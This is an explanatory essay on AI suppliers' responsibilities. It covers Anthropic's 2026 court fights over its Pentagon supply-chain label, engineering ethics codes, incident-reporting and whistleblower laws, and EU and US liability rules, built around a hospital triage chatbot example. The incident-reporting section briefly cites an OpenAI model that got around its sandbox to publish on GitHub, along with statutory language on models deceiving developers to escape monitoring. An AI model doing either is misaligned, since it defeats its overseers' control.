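American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into the model and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

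In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

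On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might force it to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. Lin pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied the company was essential to it.

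Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract language.

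#### Should a supplier limit military policy?

In a social media post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. The argument behind the accusation can be made better than he made it there. Voters can remove a government that fights badly, but not a software company. Congress and the courts already decide what the military may do. A commander also needs to know that a tool will keep working during an operation, even one its maker opposes.

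Michael gave two pieces of evidence that Anthropic wanted more than ordinary contract terms. He said its leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call in real time if it needed an exception to a ban, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling at length, Anthropic suggested the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding. Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to it.

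The argument about accountability is a good reason for the government to decide what the military does, but it doesn't mean a particular company has to help. A supplier dictates policy only if the buyer has no alternative, and Hegseth himself told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". The real-time exception would have been a bad arrangement, though, because a commander who had to telephone a company for permission would depend on its judgement at a critical moment. If a flat ban is agreed in advance, the military can plan around it.

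Anthropic's two bans also rest on different kinds of authority. The objection to autonomous weapons was about what Claude can reliably do, which its developer is well placed to know. The objection to surveillance was partly about reliability but mostly about what the law ought to forbid, on which an AI company has no special expertise. Anthropic could still decline to take part, as anyone may, but the Pentagon had less reason to defer to its judgment on surveillance.

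#### Two laws and two results

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
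| First ruling | 26 March: injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: no pause in the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Latest position | Government's appeal against the March injunction still open in October | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the company didn't meet the statute's definition of a risk. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin cancelled the section 3252 label and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and blocked the government-wide ban. But she said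 in her earlier injunction, and again in August, that the Pentagon didn't have to buy from Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. It refused to pause the label, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing on 19 May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it.

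Judge Katsas, writing for the majority in September, held that the second statute requires no bad motive and depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch for a model once the Pentagon has it. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

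That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every developer that trains its own models. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before using it, as the District Court for the Northern District of California noted. Testing can miss things, but nothing in either ruling shows that the risk was higher with Anthropic than with a rival that had signed.

Judge Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside sabotage and malicious functions, means deliberate and deceptive subversion, and that Congress didn't have in mind a contractor openly enforcing its terms. Her reading seems more natural, because a company that states its limits before the sale isn't hiding them from the buyer. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says in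 *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for any technology company that sells to the military.

The difference in the statutes' wording explains only part of the two courts' disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, whereas Lin had found that public criticism was a substantial motive.

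The section 4713 label still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but the broader bans are void. In its rehearing request, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case.

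#### The price of refusing

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These are a company's forecasts in its own lawsuit, and they assume bans that Lin's orders have since blocked. More than a hundred business customers also contacted Anthropic with worries about the label, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These reactions are better evidence that a provider that refuses one client can lose business far beyond that client.

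An ordinary client such as the hospital can cancel, sue and complain to other hospitals, but it can't order every federal agency to drop the vendor or threaten to compel delivery. Anthropic's case is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a vendor refuses a private client, and it could make vendors more timid than they need to be. Some of Anthropic's legal protection also depended on its client being the government. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a vendor that a hospital drops for speaking out generally can't rely on it.

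Unlike a vendor with only a few clients, Anthropic could also afford to refuse, because it had many other customers to fall back on.

The refusal may not have prevented either of the uses Anthropic objected to. Around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed that deal's protections as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

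### "Someone else will supply it anyway"

A provider that expects a rival to take the contract may conclude that refusing is pointless. The hospital's vendor could reason like this:

1. If we refuse, another vendor will supply an unchecked assistant.
2. Its assistant will be no safer than ours.
3. So our refusal won't protect any patient.
4. If refusing protects nobody, it isn't wrong to supply.

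The first premise is usually too strong. Suppose the hospital asks four other vendors, and each independently has a 20% chance of agreeing that the nurse check is unnecessary. The chance that at least one agrees is about 59%, so the refusal has a 41% chance of stopping the unchecked launch. Even if the hospital is sure to find another vendor, the refusal delays the launch. If the search takes three months, hospital staff handle the messages until then, which prevents 27 missed messages.

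The second premise can be wrong in either direction, and sometimes that helps the vendor's argument. Suppose a less careful rival would miss 40 urgent messages a month, 25 more than the staff. If the rival is 59% likely to get the contract, refusing leads to an expected 15 extra misses a month, compared with nine if the vendor supplies its own assistant. If the hospital gives in and pays for the nurse whenever no rival will do the job, refusing leads to about ten, which is still slightly worse. So a vendor can't dismiss the argument as an excuse. But to rely on it, the vendor would have to know a good deal about its rivals, and it has an obvious reason to think badly of them.

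Vendors who act on this argument can also make its first premise true. If five vendors each supply the unchecked assistant because they expect the other four to, the hospital gets it even though none of them wanted to build it. Developers racing each other face the same collective action problem.

Philosophers have mostly attacked the last step. Bernard Williams (1973), in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague offers him a job in chemical and biological weapons research, which George opposes. If he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only results count, George should obviously take it. Williams thought this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. In his view, a person who must drop his deepest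 commitments whenever someone else is about to act badly has lost his integrity.

Integrity is harder to apply to a company, which has no conscience to protect. But its engineers do, and a company can hold commitments that its staff, clients and the public rely on. Anthropic made a claim of this kind when it told the court that dropping the two limits would erode the purpose it was founded for. Williams didn't think integrity should always come first. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim can save 19 captives by shooting one, and Williams thought he probably should. If the vendor were sure that a rival would miss 40 messages a month, protecting its own integrity would be a weak reason to let that happen.

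Jonathan Glover (1975) was more sympathetic to judging actions by their results. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, he accepted that the excuse sometimes works, but argued that people who use it overlook side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others. The hospital's board and the second vendor may both ask why the first vendor withdrew.

Glover also attacked a related excuse, that one's own share of the harm is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. Feeling guilty, they switch to each taking a single bean from every villager's bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. The same reply works against companies in an AI supply chain that each say they contributed little. Dividing responsibility among the host, the model developer and the maker of the web form doesn't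 reduce the number of missed messages below 24.

### What the engineering codes require

Refusing the work protects nobody if the hospital finds another vendor and says nothing about the danger. The codes that direct engineers to warn their client also describe, less clearly, when engineers should do more than that.

The code of the NSPE, the American engineers' society, has the firmest rule. If a client insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards, the engineer must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. The code's duty of confidentiality doesn't cover disclosures that the law or the code itself requires.

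The society's ethics board applied these rules in 1989 to an engineer who had inspected an apartment building for an owner about to sell it. The contract made his report confidential. The owner told him about electrical and mechanical faults that broke the building code, and the engineer warned him that they could injure the tenants. The engineer mentioned the conversation briefly in his report but told no authority. The board held that he should have told the authorities despite the contract. In a 1982 case about waste on a defence contract, where nobody's safety was at risk, it had held that an engineer had a right to take the matter further but no duty to.

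The tenants resemble the hospital's patients, who also had no part in the contract and didn't know of the danger. But the engineer had something definite to report, because the building violated a written code. No comparable standard sets a limit on how many urgent messages an assistant may miss.

Computing codes leave more to judgement. The Association for Computing Machinery says that when leaders don't act on a risk, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. Under its joint code with the IEEE Computer Society, software engineers should disclose actual or potential dangers to "appropriate persons or authorities", and keep information confidential only where that is consistent with the public interest. Neither code names an authority. Thiokol's engineers could at least have identified the official in charge of the shuttle launch. An engineer worried about a hospital chatbot might have to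 choose between a health inspectorate, a medical device regulator and a data protection office, and each might refer her to another.

Breaking these codes also has limited consequences. A licensed civil engineer can lose the right to practise, but most people who build AI systems need no licence.

### Reporting incidents

Some laws now say whom to tell, though mostly after something has gone wrong:

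| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive incidents | Postponed with the other high-risk duties, to December 2027 or August 2028 |
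| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | The model developer | Serious incidents and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most computationally intensive models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |

The EU rule for high-risk systems fits the hospital best. The Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, and an incident counts even if the system caused the harm only indirectly. That would cover a patient who stayed at home because of a wrong reply. A client that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider as well as the authorities. Until those duties take effect, the vendor would have to look to other laws. If the assistant legally counts as a medical device, European device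 rules already require reports of serious incidents, and in the United States a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury.

SB 53 covers a much narrower set of events. Its critical safety incidents include:

- theft or unauthorised alteration of a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means contributing in certain ways to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
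- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A patient who dies after a wrong answer from the assistant fits none of these descriptions. OpenAI's long-running model, which spent an hour getting around its sandbox to publish on GitHub, might not fit either. Nobody was hurt, and a developer could reasonably doubt that the act was deceptive or showed a higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that assessment first, usually before any outsider knows about the incident. Members of the public can also report to California's Office of Emergency Services, but only if they have heard about the incident.

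Incident rules also can't replace a refusal. Before the launch, the hospital's vendor already expects 24 errors a month, but an incident report is due only after one of them has seriously hurt somebody. The EU Act does require a provider to investigate and inform the authorities when it learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health or safety, even if nobody has been hurt, but lawmakers postponed that duty along with others.

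### Protection for staff who report

The engineer who measured the 12 errors may want to report them even if her employer doesn't. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Some had also signed agreements that restricted criticism. OpenAI had threatened to take away equity that departing staff had already earned if they wouldn't sign, and dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

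SB 53 partly fills the gap. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The employee can report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, and the employer can't use a contract to prevent it. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover a salesperson at the same company or anyone at the hospital's vendor. They would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

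The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect a much wider group of AI workers nationwide.

European law already covers more people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects the staff of contractors and suppliers as well as a company's own employees. They can report directly to an authority, and to the press if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. But the directive only protects them if they report a breach, and fewer things count as breaches while the Act's high-risk duties are on hold.

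British law handles the engineer's problem better than either. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger and that speaking up is in the public interest, even if no one has broken a law. If the danger comes mainly from another organisation's conduct, the worker can also report it to that organisation. In the hospital case, the engineer could send her unedited test results to the hospital's medical director, who may have seen only her manager's version.

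## How law and contracts divide responsibility

Suppose nobody stops the launch, and the hospital runs the assistant without a nurse check. One Friday evening, the assistant tells a man with chest pain that he can wait until Monday. He has a heart attack at home and survives with permanent damage. When he asks for compensation, the hospital blames the vendor for building the assistant, the vendor blames the hospital for refusing the nurse check, and both blame the model developer, whose model misread the message.

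### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had faults, the manufacturer had removed hardware that would have stopped an overdose, and operators had got used to ignoring cryptic error messages. Several people had done their jobs badly, but no one person was solely to blame.

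Who caused the harm, who is to blame and who pays are separate questions. Causes are easy to find in the hospital case. The man would have gone to the emergency department if the model had read his message correctly, if the vendor had kept its hold on urgent messages, or if the hospital had hired the nurse. If the web form cut off the words "and my arm is numb", whoever chose the form also helped cause the harm, perhaps without doing anything wrong.

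Thompson held that people are to blame for an outcome only if they contributed to it and had no good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. The executive who read the vendor's letter and chose to launch can't plead ignorance. The vendor can't plead compulsion, because it was free to refuse even if that meant losing the customer.

The party that pays may be blameless. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes, and insurers for their customers'. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. Nissenbaum favoured strict liability for some kinds of software, partly because victims would no longer have to work out which of the many people involved was at fault.

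Two people can each be fully to blame for the same injury, even though their shares of the damages have to add up to 100%. Companies sometimes argue as if blame were divided the same way, so that the more the hospital deserves, the less the vendor does.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In his influential book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, since that party will then take the precaution whenever it costs less than the harm. By this rule, the hospital seems to be the right party to pay, because it can hire a nurse more easily than a software company can.

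But the vendor can also take a cheap precaution. Suppose five of the 12 errors in its tests came from one misread abbreviation, which the vendor can fix for $5,000. At the hospital's volume, the fix would reduce missed urgent messages from 24 a month to 14. A nurse who catches five-sixths of those would reduce them to between two and three. If a missed message does $3,000 of harm on average, the nurse prevents about $35,000 of harm a month for $20,000. Both precautions are worth their cost, so the principle supports holding both the vendor and the hospital responsible.

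That makes it hard to choose a rule:

- If the hospital pays for all the harm, the vendor has no financial reason to look for the abbreviation. The hospital could pay it to look, but only if it suspected a fault.
- If the vendor pays for everything, the hospital has no reason to hire the nurse, unless the vendor charges more to clients that refuse one.
- If they split the harm equally, the hospital saves only $17,500 a month by hiring the nurse, so it doesn't.

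A negligence rule avoids this because each party pays only if it skipped a precaution worth taking. Once the vendor has fixed the abbreviation, a hospital without a nurse has to pay for all 14 missed messages, or $42,000 a month, so hiring the nurse becomes the cheaper choice. The vendor has a similar reason to make its fix. But a court has to work out afterwards what each company should have done, and the patient usually has to prove it.

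All of this assumes that the companies can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways real companies depart from the textbook result that liability leads to efficient care. One is judgment-proofness, or having fewer assets than one might owe. A vendor worth $500,000 has no more to lose from a $30 million claim than from a $3 million one, so the larger claim gives it no further reason to be careful.

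### What the AI Act requires of each side

The EU's AI Act mostly assigns precautions in advance and leaves compensation to other laws. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, a provider of a high-risk system must give its clients instructions that include:

- the system's intended purpose;
- its tested and expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it;
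- known or foreseeable circumstances of use, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people;
- the measures that people overseeing it need to take.

The vendor's vague warning, with its advice about "appropriate human oversight", would not meet this standard. The vendor would be required to disclose most of what is in the longer letter to the hospital's executives.

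The client has duties too. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. A hospital using a high-risk system must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that the system endangers people even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, so a web form that cuts messages off after 160 characters would probably be the hospital's responsibility.

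These duties make the wording of the instructions important. If the vendor specifies that a clinician must check every urgent message, the hospital can choose the clinician but can't lawfully skip the check. A hospital that doesn't want to pay for the checks would have a reason to press the vendor to change "you must" to "we recommend".

A client can also become the provider, with all of a provider's duties, in three ways:

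1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The contract can assign the duties differently in this case.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
3. It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A hospital that bought a billing assistant and told it to triage emergencies would fall under the third. The original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system, but would still have to give the hospital technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider would not have this duty if it had clearly specified that clients must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Providers must also agree in writing with the companies that supply their model or other components on the information and access they need from them.

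None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators explained that technical standards and national supervision were running late, which made compliance harder than they had expected. A hospital that launches on 1 June 2027 will do so six months before the earlier date.

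The Omnibus also narrowed one route into the high-risk category. AI that forms part of a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component", but that term no longer includes a component meant solely for user assistance, automation, convenience or efficiency. A vendor might therefore prefer to describe its assistant as a time-saver, but this won't help much if it sells the assistant as a triage tool, because a system's legal purpose also depends on the provider's sales materials.

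### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is the more important law for compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service from that date. The 1985 rules continue to cover earlier products.

The directive expressly counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* points out that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

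A patient who has only a screenshot of the assistant's reply would struggle to prove even that much. If he shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the vendor fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

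A court also presumes a defect when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Because the AI Act's high-risk requirements have been postponed until December 2027, an injured patient can't rely on a breach of them to establish this presumption before then, although he may be able to rely on a breach of medical device rules.

Several parts of the directive bear directly on disputes between a provider and its client:

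| Argument a company might make | Result under the directive |
|---|---|
| "Our contract excludes liability" | No effect on the injured person's claim |
| "The client refused the safeguard" | Someone else's act or omission doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability |
| "Another company is liable too" | The injured person can claim the whole sum from either, and they can settle up afterwards |
| "We only made a component, and the defect came from the main product's design" | A good defence for the component maker |
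| "Nobody could have discovered the defect" | A defence in most cases, unless national law removes it |

The rule in the fourth row could protect a model developer whose model worked properly until the vendor built a badly designed assistant around it. It covers only component makers that followed the manufacturer. The vendor is the manufacturer here, so the rule doesn't protect it from the consequences of following the hospital's wishes. The rule in the last row doesn't help a vendor that measured the errors before launch.

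The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent makes. A job applicant whom a screening tool wrongly rejects can't claim under the directive either.

A separate law might have made some of those other claims easier. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022, which would have helped victims prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October the European Parliament was still divided over reviving it. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, although makers of AI products will already have to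 pay for injuries under the new product liability directive. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act is a poor substitute for a liability law, because a company that breaks it faces penalties from regulators and owes the victim nothing under the Act itself.

### Workday and the vendor as agent

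In the United States, the most closely watched case about vendor liability is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. He and other applicants allege discrimination by race, age, sex and disability. No court has yet decided whether they are right.

Workday's natural defence is that it sells software and employers do the hiring. But American discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents, meaning those who act on its behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed job applicants' discrimination claim against Workday to go ahead on the theory that it was such an agent. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains the judge's comparison with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and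 removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The applicants allege that Workday's tools did take part, by rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

The court applied the same distinction in May 2025, when it provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide age claim, but only if Workday's own AI features had processed their applications. Screening purely on criteria that an employer chose doesn't count. In June 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the judge had again refused to dismiss the claims against the company.

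More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the larger class action that the applicants want. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined. It also says that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weak evidence for either side, since most job applications end in rejection or silence. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

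So far, the court has held only that the applicants may try to prove the vendor liable as an agent. Lawyers have sometimes overstated this, as when *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025) describes the case as the first use of agency theory to hold an AI vendor directly liable for discriminatory hiring. The theory depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it wouldn't automatically apply to a patient's injury claim. Still, the hospital's vendor would have trouble comparing its assistant to a spreadsheet, because the assistant does a job that nurses used to do.

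In a smaller ruling, the court let Workday keep its bias tests of one feature confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. An employer that hopes to defend itself with its vendor's tests may therefore be unable to get them. It is safer for the employer to run its own tests or obtain the vendor's results before signing.

### When the client's chatbot is wrong

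A client can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers could apply for the reduction after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay and, as the tribunal understood it, argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

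The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?* summarises the rule the tribunal applied, which is that a company must take reasonable care to ensure the information on its website is accurate, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline had pointed out that another page gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

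A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case involved a modest sum and no injury. But the reasoning seems right, and it is stronger for a hospital, because a patient has more reason to trust his hospital about chest pain than a traveller has to trust an airline about fares. The tribunal in *Moffatt* considered only the airline's duty to its customer, so the decision doesn't settle whether a hospital could recover its loss from the company that built the chatbot.

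### Colorado's law and the federal bills

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes the replacement, SB 26-189, as narrower. SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care.

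Colorado's AI act divides duties between provider and client much as the EU does. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that developers must tell their clients about a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Clients must notify people before using the system on them. After an unfavourable decision, the client has 30 days to explain it and to tell the person how to request meaningful human review. If someone sues under the state's discrimination laws, the developer and the client are each liable for their own share of the fault, and the developer is liable only if the client used the system as intended.

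The act gives individuals no new right to sue. The state's attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must give companies 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. In the hospital case, about 48 more urgent messages would be mishandled in that time. The act might not cover the assistant at all, since telling a patient to wait may not count as a decision about access to health care.

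The attorney general has promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the promise isn't binding and leaves its key words undefined. He wants the obligations to begin at least a year after the state publishes its final rules. The complaint about vagueness is reasonable, though the promise also means that careless violations may go unpunished for a while.

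Senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue their developers. It would also stop developers from using contracts with their clients to limit that liability unreasonably. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor uses their product, provided they publish enough about how it works. That protection is based on the assumption that a professional is there to catch mistakes, but the hospital decided to do without one. Neither bill is law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January 2027.

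Some developers may accept more liability. Stanciuc writes that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. That framework would not cover an ordinary product such as the hospital's assistant.

### What contracts can shift

While legislators debate the rules, providers and clients divide most of the risk in their contracts. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. An output disclaimer states that the system may be wrong and that the client relies on it at its own risk. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover the other's losses, usually from third-party claims.

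Loring and Sevener cite a study they don't name, in which 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, often at the level of monthly subscription fees. Only 17% promised that their product complied with regulations. Ordinary software contracts often contain caps too, so the 88% figure may have little to do with AI. The low level of the caps matters more. If the hospital pays $10,000 a month and owes the injured man $3 million, a cap of one month's fees would let it recover a third of one per cent of that from the vendor, and a cap of a year's fees would let it recover 4%.

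Vendors have good reasons for some limits on their liability. A vendor that charges $120,000 a year can't insure every client against unlimited losses without charging much more. It also can't control whether a client reads the instructions. Farrer & Co point out that a company selling a generic product on standard terms is likely to have effective protection, unless it misrepresented or seriously oversold what the product can do. The more it has adapted the system to one client's use, the more likely it is to be liable.

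Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't use a contract to exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and most other exclusions in standard terms have to be reasonable.

#### "We built what they asked for"

A vendor can sometimes argue that a defect came from the client's specifications. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this the contract specification defence and advises vendors to document each client's exact specifications. Under American law, a manufacturer that follows a buyer's design is generally not negligent unless the design is so obviously dangerous that no reasonable manufacturer would follow it.

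The American defence would suit a vendor that had built an assistant to a hospital's own detailed design and had no reason to doubt it. In the hospital case, however, the vendor designed the assistant and the hospital only refused a safeguard. The vendor also advised against the launch in a letter, so it would struggle to argue that it saw no obvious danger. The English subcontractor who propped up the roof as instructed faced the same difficulty.

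#### Giving risk to the party in control

*AI Deliverables and Liability*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, proposes a compromise between vendors that disclaim everything and clients that expect a guarantee. The vendor would bear the risks of producing the work, such as poor testing or failure to meet the specification. The client would bear the risks it controls, such as bad data, its own modifications, and use outside the agreed purpose. The vendor would also not be liable for losses caused by the client's failure to carry out "an agreed safeguard", such as human review.

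The firm writes mainly about vendors that use AI to produce code or reports, but the idea also works for live systems. It is better than a blanket disclaimer because each party still has a reason to take the precautions that only it can take. It also resembles a negligence rule that the parties write for themselves.

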